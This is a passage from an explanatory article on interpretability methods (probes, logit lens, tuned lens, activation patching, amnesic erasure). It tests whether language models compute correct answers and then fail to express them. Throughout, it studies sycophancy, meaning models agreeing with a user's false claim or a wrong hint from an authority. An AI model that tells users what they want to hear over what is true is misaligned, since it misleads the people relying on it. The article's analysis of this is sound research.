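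Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern. They applied their probe at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. On trivia questions, the probe's AUC was 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the model's outputs. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some kinds of question where the model showed no preference for the correct answer. They suggest that mechanisms favouring likely text may override those favouring truth, but choosing among samples doesn't test this, because the probe scored each correct answer on the run that produced it. On runs that produced a wrong answer, the probe may have detected only that the answer was wrong.

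Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model can represent an answer as wrong without having information about which answer is right. Questions with only two possible answers avoid this problem, because information that YES is wrong is also information that NO is right.

### A misplaced threshold

Each of the two possible answers in Villuri and colleagues' logic task is a single token, so the researchers could compare the probe with the gap between the model's YES and NO logits on the same run. For Qwen3-0.6B, the gap had an AUC of 0.887 and the probe 0.964, so most of what the probe could recover was already in the output scores.

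The model nevertheless answered YES every time because the mean gap was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point at which the answer changes from YES to NO. The researchers fitted a new threshold of about 2.93 logits on 29 of the 30 argument structures and applied it to the remaining one, repeating this until each structure had been left out once. This correction raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Placing the threshold at the median gap worked equally well and required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid, not which ones.

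The paper reports that the average gaps for valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 within-group standard deviations apart. If the gaps in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the expected AUC is Φ(1.72/√2) ≈ 0.89, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the best possible accuracy with one threshold is Φ(1.72/2) ≈ 0.81. Both values match what the researchers measured. On the same assumption, the average gap was about 3.3 logits for valid conclusions and 2.5 for invalid ones.

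The correct answer for an invalid conclusion is NO. In the toy model's terms, the information about validity pushes the model towards NO by about 0.4 logits on average, and a constant bias pushes it towards YES by about 2.9. The average margin of the correct answer over the false one is therefore 0.4 − 2.9 = −2.5. The information contributes to the score, but the bias is about seven times as strong.

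The bias depends heavily on the prompt. Adding four worked examples moved the mean gap from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero, and accuracy rose to 82%. The AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893 on the questions used for this comparison. Villuri and colleagues also varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. Among the 90 combinations that used meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the mean gap moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The AUC varied much less.

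The base version of the 0.6B model already answered YES almost every time, before any instruction tuning, so training to please users did not create the bias.

The result was quite different when the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, such as B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one. With one ordering of the options, the AUC of Qwen3-4B's gap fell to 0.03, meaning that the model's scores distinguished valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but in reverse. This corresponds to a negative *w* in the toy model, so moving the threshold could not help. It also shows that information can be inverted without an instruction to lie. Villuri and colleagues attribute the inversion in this case to the model attaching the letters to the wrong verdicts.

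### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

Villuri and colleagues use the two AUCs to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might carry no information about the truth. In *miscalibration*, the gap between the answer scores ranks the questions well, but the threshold is in the wrong place. This is the only one of the three problems that fitting a threshold can repair. In *misalignment*, a probe ranks the questions well but the gap does not, so the model seems to have computed a verdict that does not reach these scores. In *absence*, neither the probe nor the gap ranks the questions well.

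To check that the method can show when the correct information is absent, the researchers built a task in which an ant follows moves on a grid and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. Each false statement gives the correct endpoint of another route, so the statement alone doesn't indicate whether it is true, and a probe given only the statement had an AUC of exactly 0.5. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time.

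| Task and model | Correct written answers | AUC of the YES–NO gap | Probe AUC | Correct with one fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen3-0.6B | 50% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| Logic, Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| Logic, Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |
| Grid, 2–3 moves, Qwen3-0.6B | 50% (always YES) | 0.587 | 0.704 | – |
| Grid, 4–6 moves, Qwen3-0.6B | 50% (always YES) | 0.538 | 0.581 | – |

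On the longer routes, the probe found almost nothing, even with 1,600 examples. The model's answers were the same as in the logic task, but here it had apparently failed to work out where the ant was. On the shorter routes, it seems to have partly worked this out, and the probe recovered noticeably more than the output scores did.

These categories correspond only loosely to the six histories. Miscalibration is a case of outweighed information. In misalignment, the information may be unread or read elsewhere, because a probe can find a direction that the model doesn't use. Absence covers absent and pre-empted information, as well as information that a linear probe can't recover.

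A low AUC for the output scores is also weaker evidence than a high one. In the toy model, suppose *w* is 1 on every question but *p*, the push from everything else, varies widely across questions. The scores then rank the questions poorly even though the model uses the truth signal every time. A probe can do better by ignoring whatever causes *p* to vary. The difference between the two AUCs therefore doesn't measure how much information went unused, and a researcher who finds a large difference still has to intervene on the activations.

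### What a correct ranking implies

If the output scores rank the questions correctly, something that favours the correct answer has affected them. If the answers are still wrong because all the scores are shifted in one direction, the model used the information, but a constant bias outweighed it. This best explains most of the 0.6B model's errors on the logic task. It doesn't explain every error, because an AUC of 0.887 means that about one in nine pairs of questions with different correct answers is ranked in the wrong order.

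The ranking also doesn't show which information the scores depend on. They could depend partly on how plausible a conclusion sounds, which the probe could detect without the premises. Villuri and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they cannot show that the scores depend on the same signal the probe found.

The same comparison would work for the Sydney example. A researcher could collect prompts in which users insist on true claims and prompts in which they insist equally firmly on false ones, then measure how far the logit for agreeing exceeds the logit for disagreeing. If the model always agrees but the gap is reliably smaller for false claims, information that the claims are false is reaching the scores, and the user's insistence is outweighing it. The text-only and plausibility controls matter here too.

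All of Villuri and colleagues' models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and their questions are synthetic and in English. Under the main prompt, the bias towards YES had disappeared by 4 billion parameters, so it may explain little about larger models' errors. Even one-word answers can fail in other ways. Qwen3-8B's scores ranked the conclusions almost perfectly, but its written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO.

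Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* that, for factual questions with many possible answers, the correct answer is often among the model's high-probability candidates when it answers wrongly or says it is unsure. They propose measuring such knowledge with Hits@k. Their finding suggests that the output scores contain unexpressed knowledge here too, although Gekhman and colleagues found correct answers that were never sampled, which shows that some correct answers have very low probabilities.

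Longer answers are harder still, because the text itself can reveal whether the answer is correct. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten visible features, such as length and formatting, predicted correctness better than a probe did. For Qwen3-4B, the features had an AUC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818 under the stricter standard of correctness. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognise from the text alone. Labelling answers as correct when they contained certain keywords also made probes look successful, because the labels then depended on the wording. Orgad and colleagues used automatic rules to label most of their datasets, but their questions mostly have short, definite answers, so the problem may be less severe there.

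## Following the answer from layer to layer

The output scores show which answer the model favours at the end of its computation, but not how that preference developed. A model that answers "Sydney" may have favoured "Canberra" halfway through and then switched, which would mean that the correct answer formed and later layers overrode it. Or it may have favoured "Sydney" from the moment it favoured either city, in which case the user's claim may have prevented the correct answer from forming. The logit lens can help to tell these cases apart because it scores both answers after every layer.

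### Reading a trace

For a token *t* after layer *l*, the lens computes

logitₗ(*t*) = *u*ₜ · Norm(*h*ₗ)

Here *h*ₗ is the residual stream at the last position, *u*ₜ is the token's unembedding vector, and Norm is the normalisation the model applies just before unembedding, which rescales the stream to a standard size. After the last layer, the lens performs the same calculation the model uses to get its output, so it must reproduce that output exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which studies why models use words that the prompt forbids, confirms this for every prompt it tests.

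The scores below are invented. Each cell gives the lens's logits for Canberra and Sydney in a 32-layer model, with the margin in brackets.

| Layer | Plain question | Pressure, late suppression | Pressure, pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1, 1 (0) | 1, 1 (0) | 1, 1 (0) |
| 16 | 2, 2 (0) | 2, 2 (0) | 2, 2 (0) |
| 20 | 5, 3 (+2) | 5, 3 (+2) | 3, 4 (−1) |
| 24 | 8, 4 (+4) | 7, 5 (+2) | 3, 6 (−3) |
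| 28 | 10, 5 (+5) | 7, 8 (−1) | 4, 8 (−4) |
| 32 | 12, 6 (+6) | 6, 10 (−4) | 5, 9 (−4) |

Both pressured runs end with a margin of −4, so we can't tell them apart by their output scores. But in the late-suppression run, Canberra leads at layers 20 and 24 before Sydney overtakes it. In the pre-emption run, Sydney leads as soon as the scores separate, at the layer where Canberra takes the lead on the plain question.

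Late suppression therefore requires the correct answer to lead at a middle layer and lose the lead later in the same run. The correct answer's score doesn't have to fall. Between layers 24 and 28 of the late-suppression run, Canberra's score stays at 7, and it loses the lead only because Sydney's score rises from 5 to 8.

Average accuracy at each layer gives only partial evidence of how often the correct answer takes the lead and then loses it. Suppose the correct answer leads on 60% of runs at a middle layer and on 50% at the end. At least 10% of runs must have lost the lead, but the share could be as high as 50% if other runs gained it. A researcher who keeps the trace of each run can count the losses directly.

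Searching every layer for a lead also makes one too easy to find. If the early scores were pure noise, Canberra would lead at one or more of ten layers in about 999 runs out of 1,000. The researcher should use a separate set of questions to choose the layer or the size of lead that counts. The lead should also shift to the new correct answer when the question names a different country, because a lens that favoured "Canberra" at layer 20 for every country would produce the same trace for Australia.

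A genuine lead for Canberra is some evidence that the model used the correct information. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so whatever the first 20 layers have written in Canberra's favour still counts towards the final margin, unless later layers cancel it or normalisation shrinks it. If it does still count, the model used the information, but support for the false answer outweighed it. However, a later component might respond to Canberra's lead by writing an equal amount in the opposite direction, which would cancel the lead's effect, and the trace alone can't rule this out.

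### Wrong labels in the prompt

The best-known evidence for late suppression comes from *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied how models respond to wrong examples. Each prompt listed up to 40 labeled inputs, followed by a new input for the model to label. In the misleading version, the labels were wrong in a consistent way, so a prompt might label every vegetable "sport". The researchers applied the logit lens to 11 open-weight models on 14 datasets for classifying text, for example by sentiment or topic.

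Accuracy tended to rise from layer to layer when the prompt's labels were correct. When they were wrong, it followed a similar course at first, then diverged at what the paper calls the "critical layers" and declined. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of prompt reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

The researchers call this decline "overthinking", because stopping the model early gives better answers. They also set different parts of the late layers to zero, with these results on the wrongly labelled prompts:

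| Model | Full model | All late layers zeroed | Only late attention heads zeroed | Only late MLPs zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

GPT-J gained about 10 percentage points, but GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three, gained less than one, which is smaller than the standard error of about 1.5 points. GPT-NeoX also gained half a point on correctly labelled prompts. The effect also depends on the wording of the prompt. On one sentiment dataset, accuracy rose and then fell with 10 of the 15 prompt formats.

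Zeroing every layer after the 16th leaves the residual stream as it was after layer 16, so the model's output is exactly what the lens shows at that layer. The result is therefore not independent evidence for the lens's findings. Zeroing only the attention heads in those layers is more informative, because the MLPs still run. In GPT-J, this produced almost the whole gain, which suggests that the damage comes from information that late heads copy from the wrong labels earlier in the prompt.

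All these figures are averages over items. For GPT-J, they imply that between 10% and 48% of runs were right at layer 16 and wrong at the end. Halawi and colleagues counted a two-class answer as right if the correct label's probability was above that label's own median across the dataset, to correct for a model's general preference for one label. The correct label can pass this test while the false one is still more probable, so the figures don't show that the correct label was the more probable one on any particular run. Without the correction, accuracy at early layers fell to chance on some datasets, although stopping early still often beat the full model.

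Much of the accuracy loss from wrong labels had also appeared by layer 16. The full GPT-J model was 28 points less accurate with wrong labels than with correct ones, and the difference was already 16 points after layer 16. On some runs, then, the wrong labels may have prevented the correct answer from ever ranking first.

### The heads that copy wrong labels

To explain the late decline, the researchers looked for what they call false induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier part of the prompt that resembles the current one and copies what came next. A false induction head copies wrong labels in this way. When the new input is "beet", for example, it attends to the label "sport" that followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale".

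Using only a toy dataset, the researchers scored each head in GPT-J by how much more it attended to labels of same-class examples than to other labels. They then set the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. Across the 14 real datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels by 38.9% on average, while zeroing five random heads barely reduced it. Accuracy with correct labels fell by only 1.3 points. On the toy dataset, the chosen heads raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's on average, while for random heads the difference was close to zero.

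This is good causal evidence about where the false answer comes from, but less about the correct one. In the toy model, removing the heads reduces *p*, the pressure towards the false answer, but doesn't change the truth signal, so it doesn't test whether that signal was counteracting the pressure.

The heads may even depend on the correct information. To copy the label of other vegetables, a head needs some indication that a beet is a vegetable, and the same fact identifies the correct label. If the model had represented the beet as an animal, the head would presumably have copied the animals' label. If the heads do work this way, the model is at least partly inverting the correct information. Halawi and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

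*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gives a clearer example of a late fall that depends on the correct answer. The prompts contained 16 examples of addition in which every sum was one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, so the answer that fits the pattern for 3 + 3 is 7. The researchers applied the lens to Gemma-2 9B on 100 such prompts and compared the results with those for ordinary addition. The curves separated noticeably only after layer 25, and the score of 6 relative to 7 dropped sharply after layer 38. The paper concludes that the model adds normally and then applies a "+1" step in late layers. If so, the model gets 7 from 6, and would have answered 6 if it had first arrived at 5. But the lens would show the same late drop in the score of 6 if some unrelated influence had suppressed it.

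A word's probability can also fall in the late layers because the model is following the prompt. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, when a 28-layer model avoided a word the prompt had forbidden, the word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then dropped. When the model used the word anyway, the probability kept rising.

### A lead on nearly every run

A more recent experiment comes closer to showing late suppression on individual runs. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog ("barks, fetches sticks"). Six models with up to 8 billion parameters chose "dog" over "cat" at most 12% of the time. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the lens scored "dog" above "cat" on nearly 100% of runs at layers 9 to 11 and on none by layer 14. Because the average fell from nearly 100% to zero, "dog" must have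 lost its lead on almost every individual run.

However, all the test items in this comparison described dogs. A lens that favoured "dog" at layers 9 to 11 regardless of the description would give the same result. There is some reason to suspect this, because with a balanced mix of labels, accuracy was also near 100% at those layers but only 49% at the end. Liu argues that comparing the two kinds of prompt controls for any bias in the lens, but a bias towards "dog" would affect both equally. Applying the lens to descriptions of cats at the same layers would show whether the lead follows the correct answer.

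### When the user states an opinion

The Sydney example is closer to the experiments in *When Truth Is Overridden*, which told seven models that the user believed a wrong option on four-option exam questions. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions the models could not have answered correctly even without the user's opinion, so they overstate how often a model abandoned a correct answer.

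To follow the answers through Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers converted the lens's four logits at each layer into a "decision score":

DS(*x*) = (*l*ₓ − *l*_min) / (*l*_max − *l*_min)

The option with the highest logit gets a score of 1 and the one with the lowest gets 0. This scaling magnifies tiny differences when the model has no real preference. For example, logits of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.05 become 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. The scores at early layers therefore mean little, and neither the correct option nor the user's option stood out in layers 1 to 10. The plain and pressured runs separated between layers 16 and 19. The model came to prefer the correct option on plain runs and the user's option on pressured runs, with a turning point at about layer 19.

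The paper describes this as the opinion overriding what the model has learned. But it also reports that, under pressure, "the model never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer", and that the opinion prevents such a preference from emerging. This is pre-emption, and the trace resembles the last column of the invented table rather than the late-suppression column. The trace doesn't rule out a weak or brief lead for the correct option, and a curve that summarises many questions could hide a minority on which that option did lead.

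Chen and colleagues' results on the same model reduce this second worry, because they used only questions on which the opinion changed a correct answer to the user's wrong one. In their lens traces, the user's option rose sharply at the same depth as the correct option did on plain runs, and in the average trace the correct option was never ahead before that. This fits their patching results, in which the opinion already had an effect several layers earlier.

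*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also points to this depth. Its prompts attributed a wrong hint to sources such as a board-certified physician. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 17 was the first layer from which the hinted option stayed at least 5 percentage points ahead of the correct one. If answers become visible only at about that layer, there is little room for the correct option to have led earlier.

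In the other two models the paper tested, the hinted option took over later, at layer 28 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 in Qwen3-8B. The paper describes the correct option's probability in Gemma as collapsing at that point, which would be late suppression if the correct option had been ahead. But the definition doesn't require the correct option to have been ahead, since a hinted option that rises from a tie also crosses the threshold.

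### Why patching the last layer locates nothing

*When Truth Is Overridden* supports its account by intervening at what it calls the critical layer, where the lens's predictions differ most between plain and pressured runs. It measures the difference with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. One passage puts the peak for Llama-3.1-8B near layer 23, but the paper names layer 32 as the critical layer and patches there. The model has 32 layers, so "layer 32" apparently means the state after the last one.

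After that layer, only normalisation and unembedding remain, so if a researcher replaces the final state at the last position with the state from a plain run, the model has to give the plain run's answer. This would happen whether the pressure had pre-empted, outweighed or inverted the correct information, and whether it had begun to affect the model at layer 5 or layer 30. The swap transfers a finished answer, so it can't show where or how the model arrived at that answer.

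The reported numbers fit this explanation. Inserting pressured states into plain runs raised Llama's agreement with the user's option to 47%. When users stated the opinion and claimed some level of expertise, Llama agreed 46% to 49% of the time. To locate the influence, a researcher has to patch earlier layers and let the remaining ones respond, as Chen and colleagues did.

### Differences between prompts

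Pandey used the lens to look for a late override in three models and found different patterns. Pandey subtracted the average lens score on prompts where the user is wrong from the average on prompts where the user is right. In Gemma-2-2B, this difference peaked at 20.1 about 73% of the way through the layers and then shrank. In Mistral-7B, it peaked later, at 94%, with a value of 6.6. In Llama-3.1-70B, it rose steadily to about 1.9 at the final layer.

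Pandey reads a peak followed by a decline as a sign that the model settles on the correct answer and later abandons it. But a difference between two sets of prompts can peak even if the correct answer never leads when the user is wrong. Suppose at some layer, agreeing with the user leads disagreeing by 30 when the user is right and by 10 when the user is wrong. The difference of 20 shows that the lens can distinguish the two kinds of claim at this layer, yet agreement leads in both cases. The steady rise in the 70-billion-parameter model is also a reason not to assume that late suppression in small models carries over to larger ones.

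### Counting letters

Models also give false answers without being pressed to. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with correct answers divided evenly between 1, 2 and 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the three counts.

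Linear probes nevertheless recovered the counts at the last token of the word, with more than 80% accuracy in most layers on words not seen in training. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information seems to be lost between the two positions.

The researchers then applied the lens to about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly. They tracked the probability of the model's answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the penultimate layer's MLP widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads by 9, and the last MLP by 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP accounted for almost all of the widening, adding about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress a correct answer that the model has already computed. They report similar patterns in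 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and after instruction tuning.

The last layers appear to shift these models toward the answer they give, relative to the correct count. But the gap between the two can widen even if the correct count was never more probable and its probability never fell. If the given answer rises from 10% to 50% and the correct count from 5% to 25%, the gap grows from 5 to 25 points while the correct count becomes five times as probable.

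Examining only wrong answers creates another problem, especially for Llama, whose wrong answers are nearly random. If the last layer added only noise, the noise would sometimes favour a wrong count, and the model would give that count. The researchers examined only those runs, so the last layer would appear to suppress the correct answer even if it favoured the correct answer just as often on other runs. Checking the runs that Llama answered correctly would help to rule this out. Qwen's results are less open to this objection because it prefers "1" so consistently, and patching gave some independent support. Copying in one late head's output from a prompt where the model favoured the correct count lowered that count's score.

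For Qwen, a general preference for "1" may be outweighing information about the count, or the information may never reach the answer scores. The ranking test from the logic task could help decide between these two explanations. If the score for "2" relative to "1" is reliably higher for words that contain the letter twice, some of the information reaches the output.

### What the lens misses and misreads

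Using patching, Chen and colleagues found an early signal of the user's opinion that the lens missed. The signal was not yet "output-ready", meaning aligned with the directions that the unembedding step uses to score tokens. The lens could miss correct information for the same reason. For example, a signal that the user's claim is false need not raise the score of "Canberra". A trace in which Canberra never leads is therefore evidence that the answer was pre-empted, but the model may still hold other information that contradicts the user.

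The result also depends on the position where the lens is applied. Researchers usually apply it at the last token, but in the letter-counting task the correct count was easier to decode at the end of the word. Answers of more than one token are harder to follow because the lens scores single tokens. *Semantic Gravity Wells* uses the first token of a longer target, which works poorly if the correct and false answers begin with the same token.

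Lens results are easiest to misread in early layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the lens assumes intermediate activations already have the format that the final unembedding step requires, but they may be organised quite differently. A low score for Canberra at layer 8 could mean that the model has not yet retrieved it, or that the model represents it in a format that the unembedding step can't decode.

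The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to correct for this. For each layer, it learns a matrix *A*ₗ and a vector *b*ₗ that translate the activations into the final layer's format before unembedding:

tuned logitₗ(*t*) = *u*ₜ · Norm(*A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ)

Researchers train these translators on general text to bring each layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final output, measured by KL divergence (*LLM Microscope*, 2025). Belrose and colleagues found the plain lens brittle on some models, according to *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026).

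*Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the plain and tuned lenses in a 12-layer model on about 205,000 tokens of text. Halfway through the layers, the plain lens ranked the correct next token first 10.8% of the time and the tuned lens 19.0%. The difference shrank in later layers and disappeared at the last one, where both reached 39.0%. In a test for late suppression, the plain lens is therefore most likely to miss a lead in the early and middle layers, so a pre-emption trace from it is worth checking with the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens on the wrong-label prompts and, according to Halawi and colleagues, found overthinking in additional models.

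The tuned lens is only a partial remedy because it learns to predict the model's final output rather than the answer the model favours at that layer. If the model usually agrees with insistent users, a translator can lower its training error by predicting "Sydney" from early signs of insistence, before the model has retrieved either city. This could hide a real lead for Canberra, although training on general text gives the translator limited opportunity to learn this shortcut.

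The tuned lens also lacks an advantage that Halawi and colleagues claim for the plain lens. When the plain lens finds the correct answer, it does so along a direction that the model itself uses to produce its output, whereas a probe can succeed along any direction. The tuned lens falls between the two, because its learned translator can turn information into a score for Canberra even if no later layer does. If both lenses show the correct answer leading and then losing on the same runs, the lead is less likely to result from errors specific to one lens.

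## Changing the representation to see whether the answer depends on it

A layer-by-layer trace can show that "Canberra" is the top-scoring answer at layer 20, but not whether the later layers would have behaved differently if it weren't. To find out, a researcher has to change the information during the run and measure how the output scores change.

### Which two runs to compare

Activation patching can trace only what differs between the original prompt and the altered one. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which applies the method to multiple-choice questions, notes that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". When they changed the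 second "John", patching missed most of the three attention heads known to copy the answer to the output. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three.

Studies of sycophancy usually compare a pressured run with a plain one, so their patches trace the effect of the pressure. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Chen and colleagues took examples on which the model always agreed with the user and copied in the plain-run outputs of four heads that carry the user's opinion. Agreement fell from 100% to 13.5%, which is good evidence that the opinion reaches the answer through these heads. But as the toy model's table shows, removing the pressure can restore the correct answer in every history except absence. *Not Just RLHF* confirms that such a swap measures the effect of the pressure. When every member of the simulated jury gave the correct answer, there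 was no pressure to undo, so restoring unpressured activations changed almost nothing.

To test the truth signal, a researcher needs two runs in which the user applies the same pressure but only one claim is true. The user could write "I'm certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Am I right?" in one prompt and correctly name Canberra in the other. Suppose the model answers "Yes" to both. Copying an activation from the Canberra run into the Sydney run should replace a signal that the claim is false with a signal that it is true. In the toy model, this reverses *t* and leaves *p* unchanged.

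The two cities differ in other ways, so the researcher also needs a third prompt that makes another false claim, for example about Melbourne. If an activation from the Melbourne run changes the scores as much as one from the Canberra run, the change depends little on whether the claim is true. The names should split into the same number of tokens so that positions line up across the prompts.

### A worked example

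The first step is to compare the output scores as described earlier, which needs no patching. For both runs, the margin here is the logit for "No" minus the logit for "Yes". Suppose the margin is −2 for Sydney and −5 for Canberra. Then some difference between the prompts affects the scores.

Next, the researcher has to choose a position and a layer. To do this, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a prompt that gave two labelled examples and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaced "Chicago" with "Toronto", making the statement true. They copied the residual stream from the Toronto run into the Chicago run of LLaMA-2-13B, one position and one layer at a time, and measured the log-probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE".

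Three groups of activations had a large effect. One probably identifies the city, and another already contains the prediction, since unembedding it gives words such as "true". Marks and Tegmark think the group between them, at the statement's last word and full stop, represents whether the statement is true. A test of the truth signal should patch this middle group, because patching the first would swap the city and patching the last would swap a finished answer. Their prompts involved no pressure, so a researcher studying sycophancy would have to repeat the search on prompts that put pressure on the model.

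At the chosen position and layer, the researcher first swaps the whole residual stream, then the output of a single component, and finally only the truth direction. If *v* is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the last swap is

*h*_patched = *h* + (*v* · *h*_source − *v* · *h*) *v*

where *h* comes from the Sydney run and *h*_source from the Canberra run. Everything at right angles to *v* stays as it was.

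A better control than the same swap along a random direction adds a random change of the same length as the one along *v*, and repeats this with many random directions. The swap alone would usually change the activation too little to be a fair comparison, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically captures only about 1/64 of the length of the difference between two activations. For swaps of whole positions, *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) uses a "placebo" that patches an equal number of randomly chosen other positions.

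The normalised effect is the ratio that Chen and colleagues use, with the Canberra run in place of the plain run:

*E* = (*m*_patched − *m*_Sydney) / (*m*_Canberra − *m*_Sydney)

These results are invented:

| Change to the Sydney run | Margin | *E* |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | 0 |
| Whole state from the Canberra run | −4.7 | 0.90 |
| One attention head's output from the Canberra run | −2.9 | 0.30 |
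| Truth direction only, from the Canberra run | −4.1 | 0.70 |
| Random change of equal length | −2.1 | 0.03 |
| Whole state from the Melbourne run | −2.3 | 0.10 |

For the truth direction, *E* = (−4.1 + 2) / (−5 + 2) = 0.70. The model answers "Yes" in every row, so counting changed answers would show no effect. The margin falls when the signal represents the claim as true, so the original signal had been pushing the model towards "No", but the user's insistence had outweighed it. The Melbourne state has only a small effect, so it is unlikely that just any change of city would produce the same result, although Canberra's close association with the word "capital" could still explain part of it.

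The ratio *E* doesn't show the direction of the change. In the toy model, reversing outweighed information moves the margin from −1 to −3, and reversing inverted information moves it from −1 to +1. The unpatched Canberra run would have the same margin as the patched run in each case, so *E* is 1 both times. The researcher therefore also has to report the change in logits.

The ratio also becomes unstable when the two runs have nearly the same margin. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), which uses a similar ratio, excludes cases in which the two baselines differ by 0.05 or less. That exclusion makes sense when the aim is to locate a known effect, but in a test for unread information it would discard the very runs in which the truth of the claim makes no difference to the answer.

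Swapping the whole state is most informative when the margin doesn't change, because the swap replaces the truth signal at that position however the model encodes it. If the margin does change, something else in the state may be responsible. Swapping a single direction is more informative when the margin changes, since an unchanged margin may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong direction.

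### Other ways to intervene

Patching can insert a correct state or corrupt one. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel Peace". Corrupting either word's embedding, the output of an attention head, or a neuron that combines their information breaks the circuit. Restoring the neuron alone repairs it, so a researcher who only inserted correct states would miss the other three parts. When a model gives a false answer, inserting a state from a run without pressure can show that later layers would respond to that state. To test whether the answer's score depended on the information that contradicts the answer, a researcher has to corrupt that information.

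The corrupted state should come from another realistic prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping matched words with adding random noise to the input. In ordinary runs, the heads that copy the answer in GPT-2 small gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they split it almost evenly between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads then recovered 49% of the logit difference, compared with 104% after a matched swap. The noise apparently disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

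**Erasure** removes information without replacing it. In amnesic probing (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), the researcher trains a linear probe for a property and projects the activations to remove the probe's directions. For an activation *h* and one direction *w* of length 1, the projection is *h* − (*w* · *h*)*w*. The researcher then trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats the process until no probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT, an older model that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how accurately the model still predicted words.

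| Property erased | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
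| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but erasing information about them did not lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in an earlier layer. The result depends on the task. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%.

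The result for grammatical relations shows why the random control matters. Erasing them almost destroyed BERT's ability to predict words, but it removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. In a second control, the researchers gave the model the erased labels back and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had also removed other information. The paper also reports no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure, but six properties are too few to establish that there is none. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that decodable information can go unused.

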